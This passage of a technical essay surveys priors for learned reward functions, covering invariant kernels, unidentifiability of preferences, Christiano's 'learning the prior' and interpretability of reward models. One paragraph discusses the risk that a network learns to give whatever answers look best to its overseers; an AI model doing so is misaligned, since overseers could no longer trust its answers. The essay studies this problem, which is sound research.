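$$\rho_\tau(\theta) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{\exp R_\theta(\tau) + \sum_{\tau' \in F} \exp R_\theta(\tau')}$$

where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total discounted reward of the path. If the expert's path earns 2 and two random paths earn 1 and 0, then $\rho = 0.67$. Adding 5 to all three totals changes nothing. Shaping adds the same starting term to every path, and the end term disappears if the paths are long enough or end in the same place, so equivalent rewards get the same value of $\rho$. With several demonstrations, each reward becomes a list of these values, and BO-IRL applies a squared-exponential kernel to the lists. This is input invariance again, except that the inputs are now reward functions.

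Balakrishnan and colleagues measured how often each method matched the expert's true reward and how many iterations it needed.

| Method | Grid world | Road network | Point-mass maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BO-IRL, invariant kernel | 70%, 16 iterations | 100%, 2 | 80%, 51 |
| BO-IRL, squared-exponential kernel | 50%, 30 | 80%, 10 | 20%, 28 |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 80%, 631 | 80%, 98 | not tested |

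The comparison between the two kernels is the fairest because everything else is the same. The invariant kernel succeeded more often in all three environments, most clearly in the maze. But the rewards had only a few parameters, and Balakrishnan and colleagues leave larger reward spaces to future work.

In a robot-arm task, the success rate rose at first and then fell as the search continued, because BO-IRL found rewards that explained the demonstrations better but did not capture the task's goal. One rewarded the gripper for being anywhere within a large distance of the target. Policy invariance could not rule out this reward because it only treats equivalent rewards alike, and this one isn't equivalent to the intended reward.

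### When the invariance is wrong

The main objection to input invariance is that the modeller may remove something people care about. A user who asks for a one-sentence summary cares about length, and someone writing to a grieving friend cares about tone. Veitch and colleagues give a subtler example, in which enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful reviews. A predictor invariant to enthusiasm cannot use anything enthusiasm affects, including the useful detail.

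An exact constraint makes such a mistake permanent. Suppose the true rewards at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ are 1 and −1, but the modeller assumes that the sign doesn't matter. Each reward has prior variance 1, and a judge gives ten scores at each point, with noise variance 1. If the scores average 1 and −1, the model predicts 0 at both points with a standard deviation of 0.22. More data of this kind would shrink the standard deviation without correcting the predictions.

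Defenders have a good reply, which is to use a soft prior. If the prior correlation between the two rewards is 0.68 instead of 1, the same scores give predictions of 0.76 and −0.76. The paraphrase penalty is also soft, since strong evidence can still lead to different rewards for two wordings.

Another reply is to make the invariance depend on the context. Crome's tied pairs teach the reward model to give style no credit when the content is irrelevant, but still allow it to reward brevity when a user asks for it. However, Crome relies on a language model to list the qualities that matter, and if that list omits tone, Crome creates no examples that teach the reward model when tone is important.

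van der Wilk and colleagues would let the data choose the invariance, by comparing how probable the observations are under each prior. In the sign-flip example, suppose a judge gives a score of 1 at $x = 1$ and another score of 1 at $x = -1$, with noise variance 0.01. If both priors have variance 1, the second score is about ten times as probable under the invariant prior as under the ordinary one. If the second score were −1, the invariant prior would make it almost impossible, and the comparison would reject the invariance.

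This test works only when the data contain the relevant contrast. In the earlier example, every helpful answer was also long, so the modeller has to either decide which quality to ignore or collect comparisons that separate helpfulness from length.

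## The case that no generic prior is enough

New comparisons can separate helpfulness from length, but some ambiguities remain however much data a modeller collects. In those cases the prior alone determines which reward the model learns. Critics of generic priors argue that smoothness and simplicity are a poor basis for that choice, because they contain no information about what people want or the mistakes people make.

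### Wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$, so any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ is a possible explanation.

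An observer who knows the environment and the person's policy $\pi$, which is exactly what the person would do in every state, still cannot rule out any reward function. This is because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and then construct three pairs that explain any behaviour perfectly:

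| Planner | Reward | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always produces $\pi$ | 0 everywhere | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in $\pi$, 0 for others | Everything the person does is ideal |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in $\pi$, 0 for others | Everything the person does is a mistake |

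A program that contains $\pi$ needs only a few more lines to produce any of these pairs. Every other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, so none can be much shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is probably longer than a degenerate one, because it has to specify how each choice departs from what the person wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state the size of this effect for each product and person. They also support the conjecture with evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. If the conjecture is right, a simplicity prior would heavily favour degenerate pairs. Such a prior typically halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so 100 extra bits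 would make the intended pair about $10^{30}$ times less probable than a degenerate one.

Reversing both parts of the intended pair, the reward and the planner, leaves behaviour unchanged. Someone who loves cake and pursues it behaves exactly like someone who hates cake and always pursues what they hate. The two explanations have similar complexity, but only up to a constant, and a difference of ten bits would change the odds by a factor of about 1,000. However, a program that minimises a reward need not be longer than one that maximises it, so simplicity gives no dependable reason to prefer the sensible explanation.

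Acting cautiously doesn't fully solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that every policy has at least half the maximum possible regret under some reward function. For a single choice between two options with rewards from −1 to 1, the maximum regret is 2. Flipping a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

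Watching the person in more environments does not help, because the observer already knows what the person would do everywhere. Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward allows all the detail to move into the other.

### Whether smoothness helps

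A Gaussian process prior with mean zero gives $R$ and $-R$ the same probability density, so it cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. Its density is highest for a reward of zero everywhere, which is the reward in the first degenerate pair. A prior that favours smooth functions gives low probability to a reward that jumps whenever the person's behaviour changes, but that eliminates only some of the bad explanations.

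Suppose a modeller gives a 90% probability to a planner that noisily picks the better option and 10% to one that noisily picks the worse option. The difference in reward between cake and salad has a zero-mean Gaussian prior. If the person picks cake 1,000 times, both planners explain the choices equally well, the first if cake has a higher reward than salad and the second if it has a lower one. The probability that the person prefers cake therefore approaches but never exceeds 90%. Neither more data nor a different lengthscale would change that limit.

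Levine and colleagues' GPIRL method avoids this problem by fixing the planner. It assumes that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, so a zero reward predicts random actions and the opposite reward predicts the opposite behaviour. The Bradley–Terry model plays the same role for comparisons. Smoothness helps these methods only after an assumption about human error has excluded the degenerate explanations.

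That assumption is often good enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current methods can perform well on many well-specified problems. But the assumption fails when people make systematic mistakes. Suppose a dieter eats cake on nine evenings out of ten. Under the Bradley–Terry model, cake is worth 2.2 more to the dieter than keeping to the diet. If the dieter overvalues immediate pleasure by 3, the same choices imply that the diet is worth 0.8 more than the cake. We can't infer the size of that bias from the choices, even with a smooth prior.

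A modeller could set a higher prior mean for health than for cake, but the prior would no longer be generic, because it would include a claim about what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann call such claims normative assumptions, because nobody can deduce them from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, which suggests that people share some of these assumptions. This is reason for optimism, since a modeller may need only a few of them.

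How a person reaches a decision is also evidence of what they want. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet. If she based the decision on her cards, she expects to win and wants the money. If she based it on Bob's confidence, she expects to lose and wants to flatter him. Her action is the same in both cases, but the algorithm behind it differs. An observer can use that difference only if they know what the variables in the algorithm represent, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

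### What unlimited data leave undetermined

Even when the planner is known, data may not identify the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of several kinds. In the paper, a reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state.

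Two kinds of ambiguity come up repeatedly. Potential-based shaping adds terms that cancel along a path. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average.

| Unlimited data | Rewards that the data cannot separate |
| --- | --- |
| Every optimal action in every state | All rewards with the same optimal actions in that environment |
| The full policy of a noisily rational expert | Rewards that differ by shaping or redistribution |
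| Paths sampled from that expert | The same, plus any change to unreachable transitions |
| Exact total scores of complete paths | Rewards that differ by shaping with a potential of zero at every start, or on unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | The same, except that the potential at the start can be any constant |
| Noisy comparisons of path fragments | Rewards that differ only on impossible transitions |
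| Noiseless comparisons of complete paths | At least those that noisy comparisons cannot separate, plus any positive rescaling |

Here a noisy comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the paths' total rewards with a known noise level. It is more informative than a noiseless one because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the two totals are. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 9 and 10. Noiseless comparisons give the same ranking in both cases. A noisy judge prefers the middle outcome to the worst 73% of the time in the first case and 99.99% in the second. Telling the cases apart matters for decisions under risk, because an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 5, which is better than a certain 1 but worse than a certain 9.

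Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity of most data sources is harmless for someone who only wants an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because of gambles like the one above.

Ambiguity about the reward can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability, and the expert's behaviour shows that the action's average reward is 1. The rewards for A and B could be 1 and 1, or 3 and −1. If A has a 90% chance in a new environment, the action is worth 1 under the first reward and 2.6 under the second. If A has a 10% chance, the action is worth −0.6 under the second reward. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result: wherever the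 transition probabilities change, shifting reward between outcomes can give an action any expected reward in the new environment without changing its expected reward in the old one.

The prior then determines the answer. Suppose the prior is smooth, each reward has variance 1, and the two outcomes are one lengthscale apart. Given an average reward of 1, the prior predicts that the action is worth 1 in the new environment, where A has a 90% chance, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Further demonstrations in the old environment would never reduce this uncertainty. If the true rewards are 3 and −1, the prediction is about 4.5 standard deviations too low, so the error bars can be far too narrow when the kernel is badly chosen.

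This is another reason to collect data in several environments. A modeller can also rule out redistribution by assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the next state, as GPIRL does. The results in the table assume unlimited data and a correct model of the expert, so real datasets leave more rewards possible.

### Asking people for the prior

Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, objects to the implicit prior of neural network training because nobody would choose it as a description of their beliefs. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that he worries especially about questions whose answers people can't check. A network might learn to give whatever answer looks best to its overseers. That rule would match accurate answers on the questions people can check, and it might be simpler to learn than a rule for answering accurately.

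His proposal is to search for background material $Z$, such as a few pages of facts and rules, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the data. Given a training set $D$ of inputs $x$ and labels $y$, the search maximises

$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x, y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z)$$

People judge how plausible $Z$ is and how probable a label is if everything in $Z$ is true. Networks learn to imitate these judgements so that the search can test many candidates. People then use the best candidate, $Z^*$, to label a random sample of the new cases, and a final network learns to label the rest in the same way.

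Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, calls it imitative generalisation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* gives the example of a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow, while some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. A network could learn the rule that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", which fits the training set as well as a rule describing what a husky looks like. A person reading the two rules would find the one about a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog much more plausible.

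Suppose people consider the sensible rule 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. If both rules predict the labels equally well, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. But if the snow rule gives the correct label a probability of 95% on some photographs and the sensible rule gives it 5%, three such photographs are enough to make the snow rule the more plausible one.

One objection is that the final network still has its own strange prior. Christiano answers that the network trains on a random sample of the cases it will face, so it only has to imitate people on similar inputs. This is a good answer for average performance, but not for rare failures. If the network would fail badly on one question in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of containing no such question. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also quotes Rohin Shah's warning that a system may not generalise as people do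 even if it has an incentive to.

Barnes describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching over long texts is difficult, and some knowledge is hard to put into words. She suggests that $Z$ could instead be a neural network with notes explaining its parts. For example, a note might wrongly label a snow detector as a husky detector. A person who saw that the detector ignored ears, tail and fur could reject the note, even though the note fitted every training photograph.

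### Judging a prior in small pieces

To outperform people, $Z$ may need to contain far more than anyone can read. Christiano originally proposed having another model produce relevant parts of it on request, perhaps with two AI systems debating what $Z$ implies. A person could then use $Z$ without reading it all, but judging its plausibility as a whole is harder.

The natural meaning of $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ is the probability that every statement in $Z$ is true, which depends heavily on how the statements are related. For 1,000 statements that are each 99% likely, this probability is about 1 in 23,000 if they are independent, but 99% if they are all rewordings of the same statement.

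*Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) examines statements that come from a generative model with a smooth latent space, an internal space in which nearby points produce similar text. Irving imagines moving in small steps from a description of a husky to "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Neighbouring statements along the way are strongly correlated, while those at opposite ends are almost independent, and there is no clear boundary between groups of related statements.

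This rules out the shortcut of treating each statement as independent of the rest given a few of its neighbours. Smaller steps always produce more neighbours. A real model has a limited number of sentences of a given length, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that tens or hundreds of correlated statements would be enough to cause trouble. It also cites an experiment in which "i can't do it" appeared directly before "i can do it" on such a path. A $Z$ that asserted both about the same task would have probability zero.

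Irving considers the weaker hope that the probabilities of all small groups of statements determine the probability of the whole. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a counterexample using a fair four-sided die. Let $A$ be the event that the roll is 1 or 2, and $B$ the event that it is 1 or 3. If $C$ is the event that it is 2 or 3, each pair of events occurs together with probability ¼, but all three never do. If $C$ is instead the event that the roll is 1, each pair again has probability ¼, and so do all three together.

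There is a small gap in this example, because the two versions of $C$ have different probabilities on their own. Someone who also judged the events one at a time could tell them apart. Replacing the second version of $C$ with "1 or 4" fixes this:

| $C$ | Each event alone | Each pair | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or 3 | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| 1 or 4 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |

Gaussian processes do not have this problem. A mean function and a kernel fully specify a Gaussian process, so judgements about two inputs at a time are enough in principle. This is an advantage of a Gaussian process prior on rewards, but it depends on assuming joint Gaussianity, and the truth values of statements cannot be jointly Gaussian.

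The people who proposed these ideas have become more doubtful about parts of them. About a year after his original post, Christiano wrote that he had moved away from using a separate model to summarise a huge $Z$. He thought $Z$ would have to resemble the structure of the ordinary trained network. Irving also thinks this is likely. The task would then be close to interpreting a network's weights, which is hard for other reasons. Barnes said in an interview that she did not think they had a version that would work, although the direction seemed right.

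*Notes on Learning the Prior* leaves open whether it is time to give up. In a reply, Irving doubted that interpretability tools would avoid the difficulty, because people still need some simplifying assumption to understand a model's statistical knowledge. He saw two ways to make the system safe. Judgements about small groups might be accurate enough to keep the remaining error within a safety margin. Alternatively, researchers might learn to extract what a model knows and restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can understand.

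### From predictions to values

Human choices can be mistaken, unlike the labels in the husky task, where the only question is which rule the labels follow. If $Z$ describes what someone wants and $y$ is a choice they made, then $P(y \mid x, Z)$ is the probability that someone with those wants would make that choice. Estimating this probability requires a planner, so Christiano's scheme would need the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, but it also offers a way to obtain them, by asking people.

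For example, one candidate $Z$ might be that the dieter prefers cake, and another that the dieter values the diet but gives in to temptation in the evening. Both could explain the same behaviour. People could judge which is more plausible, just as they could judge whether someone wants longer answers regardless of their usefulness. Their judgements would draw on much more specific knowledge than a lengthscale can express. But judgements about rationality depend on culture and on how the question is asked, so different groups might supply different priors and infer different rewards from the same behaviour.

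Judging values a few at a time has the same weakness as judging facts that way. In some situations an answer can be honest and kind, honest and brief, or kind and brief, but not all three at once. Someone who checked the principles two at a time would find every pair compatible and miss the conflict.

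## Do smooth or invariant rewards become easier to interpret?

People are more likely to notice a mistake in a reward model they understand, and supporters of function-space priors often say that rewards learned with these priors are more interpretable. "Interpretable" can mean that a person can read the prior and judge whether its assumptions are reasonable, read the learned reward, perhaps from a plot, or predict the reward of a new case. These abilities do not always go together. For example, a modeller may understand the assumption that rewards vary slowly with each of twenty features and still be unable to picture the resulting function.

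### Reading the prior

A lengthscale has the same units as the input. Suppose a reward depends on the distance to the car ahead, and its squared-exponential kernel has a lengthscale of two car-lengths. The rewards at distances two car-lengths apart have a prior correlation of 0.61, and the reward crosses its mean about once every 6.3 car-lengths on average. A driving instructor could disagree with either statement. Nobody can judge a variance of 0.01 for a single network weight in this way, because its effect on the reward depends on the rest of the network.

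An exact invariance is even easier to interpret. Anyone can evaluate the claim "Rewording an answer never changes its reward", and a person who knows the reward of one wording can use the claim to predict the reward of every other.

So the mathematics supports the claim that function-space priors are easier to read, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities. None of the experiments described below tested whether modellers interpret lengthscales correctly. A lengthscale of 32 in a language model's feature space has no familiar unit, but a modeller could still look at pairs of answers one lengthscale apart and ask whether their rewards should have a correlation of 0.61.

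Interpreting a lengthscale fitted to data requires more caution. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues generated data from Gaussian processes with known lengthscales and found that the lengthscale that made the data most probable was too long on average. Someone who takes the fitted lengthscale as the true one will therefore tend to think the reward is smoother than it is.

### What relevance weights leave out

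In Levine and colleagues' GPIRL, a feature's relevance weight measures how quickly the reward varies along that feature, not how much of the reward the feature explains. A weight of zero clearly means that the reward doesn't depend on the feature, but other values are easy to misread.

Suppose the reward is $3x_1 + 0.5\sin(6x_2)$, with both features independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The first feature explains 96% of the variance in the reward, but the second gets the larger relevance weight because its ripple needs a short lengthscale, while a long one is enough to fit the first feature's straight line. The weights also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward.

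Correlated features cause a different problem. If helpful answers are always long, the two features differ by the same amount $d$ between any two answers, and the kernel becomes

$$s^2 \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 + a_2)\,d^2\right)$$

Only the sum of the weights matters, so weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 fit the data equally well. GPIRL's penalty is 0.69 for either of the first two choices and 0.81 for the even split. GPIRL therefore favours treating one feature as relevant and the other as irrelevant, although the data cannot determine which is which. A reader who sees a weight of zero for length could wrongly conclude that length does not affect the reward.

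### Splitting a reward into small parts

An additive kernel produces a reward that people can plot piece by piece. Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, write the function as a sum of parts that each depend on only a few features:

$$f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

If each part has an independent Gaussian process prior, the whole function is a Gaussian process whose kernel is the sum of the parts' kernels. With a one-dimensional kernel $k_i$ for each feature, the first two orders are

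$$k(x, x') = \sigma_1^2 \sum_i k_i(x_i, x_i') + \sigma_2^2 \sum_{i<j} k_i(x_i, x_i')\,k_j(x_j, x_j')$$

The variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ control how much of the reward comes from single features and how much from pairs.

For the driver who likes speed but fears the police, let speeding and the presence of police be yes-or-no features, and let each $k_i$ be 1 when two situations match on feature $i$ and 0 otherwise. The observed rewards are 1 for speeding with no police around and 0 for driving slowly, with or without police. The table shows what the model predicts for speeding near police when every variance in the kernel is 1.

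| Parts in the kernel | Predicted reward | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single features only | 1 | 0 |
| Single features and the pair | 0.43 | 1.46 |
| The pair only | 0 | 1 |

The model with only single-feature terms is the easiest to read, since two small plots describe it completely. But it assigns speeding near police a reward of 1 with certainty, when the driver would give it a negative reward. Adding a term for the pair of features makes the model harder to read, but its prediction becomes appropriately uncertain.

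Additive kernels can also improve accuracy. On a dataset about concrete, Duvenaud and colleagues report a squared error of 0.089 for the full additive kernel, compared with 0.157 for a squared-exponential kernel and 0.149 for a kernel using only single features. Based on the fitted variances, single features accounted for 71% of the variation, so plots of those features showed much of the model.

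They suggested reading the fitted variances as the share of the function that comes from each order of interaction. This reading can be badly wrong. On the pumadyn dataset, it assigned 99.5% of the function to interactions among all eight features, which nobody could plot. Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022), in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, later explained over 99% of the variance in the same dataset with two curves and one surface.

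They attribute the difference partly to the fact that the parts are not unique. Adding a constant $\Delta$ to $f_1$ and subtracting it from $f_2$ leaves the total unchanged, and parts with many features can absorb effects that belong to parts with few. (This is the function-space version of having many equivalent weights for one function.) Their solution is to make each part average to zero over the inputs:

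$$\int f_i(x_i)\,p_i(x_i)\,dx_i = 0$$

Here $p_i$ is the distribution of feature $i$. A part with several features must average to zero over each of them, and a separate constant captures the overall mean. In a test with a known function of two features, nine runs of the ordinary additive model reached three different solutions, while all nine runs of the constrained model recovered the same, correct parts. The modeller can then rank the parts by the share of variance each explains.

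Lu and colleagues prove that the parts satisfy their conditions when the features are independent. When the features are correlated, the variances of the parts no longer sum to the variance of the reward. If $f = x_1 + x_2$ and each feature has variance 1, a correlation of 0.9 gives the reward a variance of 3.8, while the variances of the two parts sum to 2. The other 1.8 comes from the covariance between the features and can't be assigned to either one alone. If the features are identical throughout the data, $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ describe the reward equally well, and both have mean zero if the features do.

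Learned embeddings are even harder to interpret. A language model with 2,048 features would need 2,048 curves and about 2.1 million surfaces, and the features on their axes would have no names. There is good evidence that additive models are readable when they have a handful of meaningful features, but it comes from ordinary prediction problems rather than learned rewards.

### Explaining a reward after training

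*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that restricting a reward function to a readable form, such as a decision tree, can reduce performance. Many researchers instead train a reward function without this restriction and try to explain it afterwards.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, believed they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. They used saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward responds to each part of an image. One kind uses the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel, and another blurs a region and measures how much the reward changes. They then tested their interpretations on handmade counterfactual inputs, which might never occur naturally.

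In the first environment, an agent moves around a small grid and earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block in one of two corners. The network received the images before and after each move and learned from the true rewards. Its saliency map showed almost no response to the image before the move, which was surprising because the true rule uses that image to locate the goal.

Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which gives a reward of 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 otherwise. This rule works in the original environment because the agent hides the goal block by covering it. The counterfactual inputs supported their guess. The network gave a reward close to 1 when the goal was removed, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent covered one. With many goals, it gave a large negative reward.

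They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward depended mainly on the score display. In Breakout it depended on the ball instead, because the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful.

These explanations were correct about the reward but poor at predicting behaviour. In a new grid with two goals, the learned reward was quite different from the true one, but agents trained on either performed almost equally well. The Atari results show the same problem. The table gives the true return of agents trained on the learned reward, as a percentage of the return of agents trained on the true reward in the same game.

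| Game | Score visible | Score hidden | Effect of hiding the score on the learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 39% | 35% | Almost none |
| Seaquest | 41% | 58% | Much noisier |

The learned reward for Seaquest looked broken without the score, but agents trained on it did relatively better. Michaud and colleagues explain that existing methods treat all changes in a reward as equally important, even though doubling every reward doesn't change behaviour and swapping the rewards of the two best states can change it a lot. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reached a similar view of saliency maps for game-playing agents. They recommend using the maps to explore hypotheses, not as explanations.

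Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, try to make a learned reward easier to interpret by replacing it with an equivalent one before plotting it. They search over potential-based shaping, which never changes the best behaviour, for the version that scores best on a chosen objective. One objective favours sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, and the other favours smooth rewards, which give similar amounts at consecutive steps.

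The robot that earned 10 for moving from A to B to C can earn 0 and 10 for its two steps or, after shaping, 4.74 and 4.74. The smoothness cost is lower for the equal rewards, while the logarithmic version of the sparsity cost, which averages $\log(1 + |r|)$, is lower for 0 and 10. Both sets of rewards describe the same goal, so which one is simpler depends on what the reader finds easy to follow. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing people several versions of a reward function.

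Their method worked well on a simple reward that they had obscured themselves. They added shaping, including random shaping, to a grid with one rewarding square, and the method recovered something close to the original reward. Rewards learned from simulated demonstrations or comparisons on the same grids still looked very noisy after processing. In mountain car, the valley task that Qiao and Beling also used, the learned rewards became clearly simpler but kept some noise, and sparsity worked better than smoothness.

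Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, because the method produced clean plots from shaped versions of the true mountain-car reward. A smoother plot would have hidden those errors. However, they judged the plots' readability themselves and did not test other people. They also applied smoothness after training and over time, so their results don't show whether a smooth prior produces a more readable reward.

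### Named features for language-model rewards

Some recent work on chatbots tries to name the features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, where each feature ideally represents one concept. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts one inside a reward model and trains the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that people can trace a score back to a few features. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions related to preferences and trains a single-layer reward model on them.

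If the final layer is linear, each feature's contribution is its activation times its weight. This is the most readable kind of additive reward, and it addresses the problem of unnamed axes. Its value depends on how accurate the names are, since a feature labelled "polite" may also respond to length. Both methods change the features from which the model computes the reward. They were not designed to compare priors, so they provide no direct evidence that a smooth or invariant prior makes a language-model reward easier to read.

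### Predicting the reward of a new case

People often can't use a reward function just by reading it. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that people may understand every feature and weight and still be unable to work out the best plan. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people who chose between reward functions reported an average workload of 3.19 when they saw only the rewards and 1.96 when they also saw an alignment score for each one.

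The argument that people can predict smooth rewards more easily comes mostly from psychology. In function-learning experiments, people see pairs of numbers from an unknown function and predict its value at new inputs. *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* (Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues) models these people as having a Gaussian process prior with several possible kernels. The prior gives rising straight lines a probability of 50%, falling lines 40%, quadratic curves 9%, and other smooth functions 1%.

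The model was tested on published data from 13 learning tasks. People's average errors were 0.10 to 0.20 for straight lines, 0.24 to 0.28 for quadratics, and 0.68 for a cyclic function. The full model's errors had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's errors, compared with 0.75 for a squared-exponential kernel alone and 0.77 for the best earlier model in the comparison. So smoothness is only part of what makes a function easy for people to learn, because they also expect straight lines.

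*A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews an experiment that shows how strongly people expect a rising line. Participants were arranged in chains, and each person learned a function from the previous person's answers. Whether a chain started with a falling line, a U-shape or random points, the answers tended to end up near a rising line with a slope of 1.

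The standard smooth prior can produce a reward that is smooth but hard for people to predict from a few of its values. Suppose a reward is 0, 1 and 2 at inputs 0, 1 and 2. Most people would expect about 4 at input 4. A Gaussian process with a mean of zero, a squared-exponential kernel and a lengthscale of 1 predicts 0.29, because it returns to its mean away from the data. A kernel with a linear part would match people's expectations better.

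Smoother functions look more predictable to people. In *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions* (2015), Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues showed 47 people 50 scatter plots each and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how well they could predict a new point. The plots varied in smoothness, noise and number of points. The average correlation with people's ratings was 0.36 for smoothness, −0.24 for noise and a negligible 0.06 for the number of points.

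The participants never had to make a prediction, so the study measured their confidence, not their accuracy. If people are about as confident with 10 points as with 50, as the study's result suggests, a smooth plot of a learned reward could reassure them even when very few comparisons support it. Schulz and colleagues also varied how jagged the functions were but not the lengthscale, which is the setting modellers usually adjust.

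Wilson and colleagues inferred kernels from people's predictions. They asked people to continue a curve, treated each answer as a sample from a shared posterior, and looked for the kernel that best explained the answers. In one experiment, 20 people continued functions whose values stayed correlated over long distances. The inferred kernel reflected these long-range correlations, which a squared-exponential kernel fitted to the same data missed.

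In another experiment, 40 people continued a sawtooth and a step function. Many drew sensible continuations despite the sudden jumps in both functions, whereas predictions from standard kernels soon returned to the mean or captured little structure. A reward with sharp thresholds can therefore be easy for people to predict if the thresholds follow a pattern they recognise.

They also tested which explanations people prefer. Participants saw five data points and seven curves that fitted them, and ranked the curves by how well they explained the data. Across 200 rankings, the curve with the most probable lengthscale came first 37% of the time. The curve that had actually generated the data and two smoother alternatives each came first 15% to 18% of the time, and the more complicated curves did worse. If people like smooth curves, they could approve a reward that is smoother than their own preferences.

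Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) ran the closest test with actual reward functions in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They wrote smooth and irregular rewards for a 5 by 5 grid and for a set of colours, then showed people simplified heat maps. Participants ranked features by importance and chose the path they thought would earn the most. The table shows how strongly their scores correlated with the error in the heat map, for 45 people in each setting.

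| Reward | Ranking features | Choosing a path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth grid | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Smooth colours | −0.47 | Weak |
| Irregular colours | −0.40 | Weak |

Sanneman and colleagues take the stronger correlations for ranking features as some evidence that smooth rewards are easier to explain in simplified form. This result is tentative, partly because a stronger correlation means that people's understanding depended more closely on the quality of the heat map, not that they understood the smooth reward better. The path results for the grid point slightly the other way. The researchers also wrote the rewards themselves, so no prior was involved.

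The claim that smooth priors help people predict learned rewards therefore rests on analogy. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) varies the prior used to choose questions. It tests whether an "informed prior" helps a robot learn a better reward and whether explanations make the questions easier to answer, but not whether people can predict what the robot has learned.

A direct experiment would be fairly simple. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) already tested how well people could predict a robot's behaviour in new environments after watching it. Researchers could train two reward models on the same comparisons with different priors, show people the same kind of explanation for each, and ask them to predict the scores of new answers. The test would have to include answers the models score wrongly. Otherwise, people could do well by reporting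 their own preferences without understanding either model.

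## Do function-space priors keep a reward model reliable under optimisation?

A person inspecting a reward model can check only a few answers, while an optimiser may search through thousands and keep whichever scores highest. Supporters of Gaussian processes argue that a good prior protects against this search by leaving the model uncertain about unfamiliar answers, which the optimiser can then avoid.

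### How a penalty keeps an optimiser near the data

Suppose an optimiser maximises the posterior mean minus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation:

$$\mu(x) - k\sqrt{v(x)}$$

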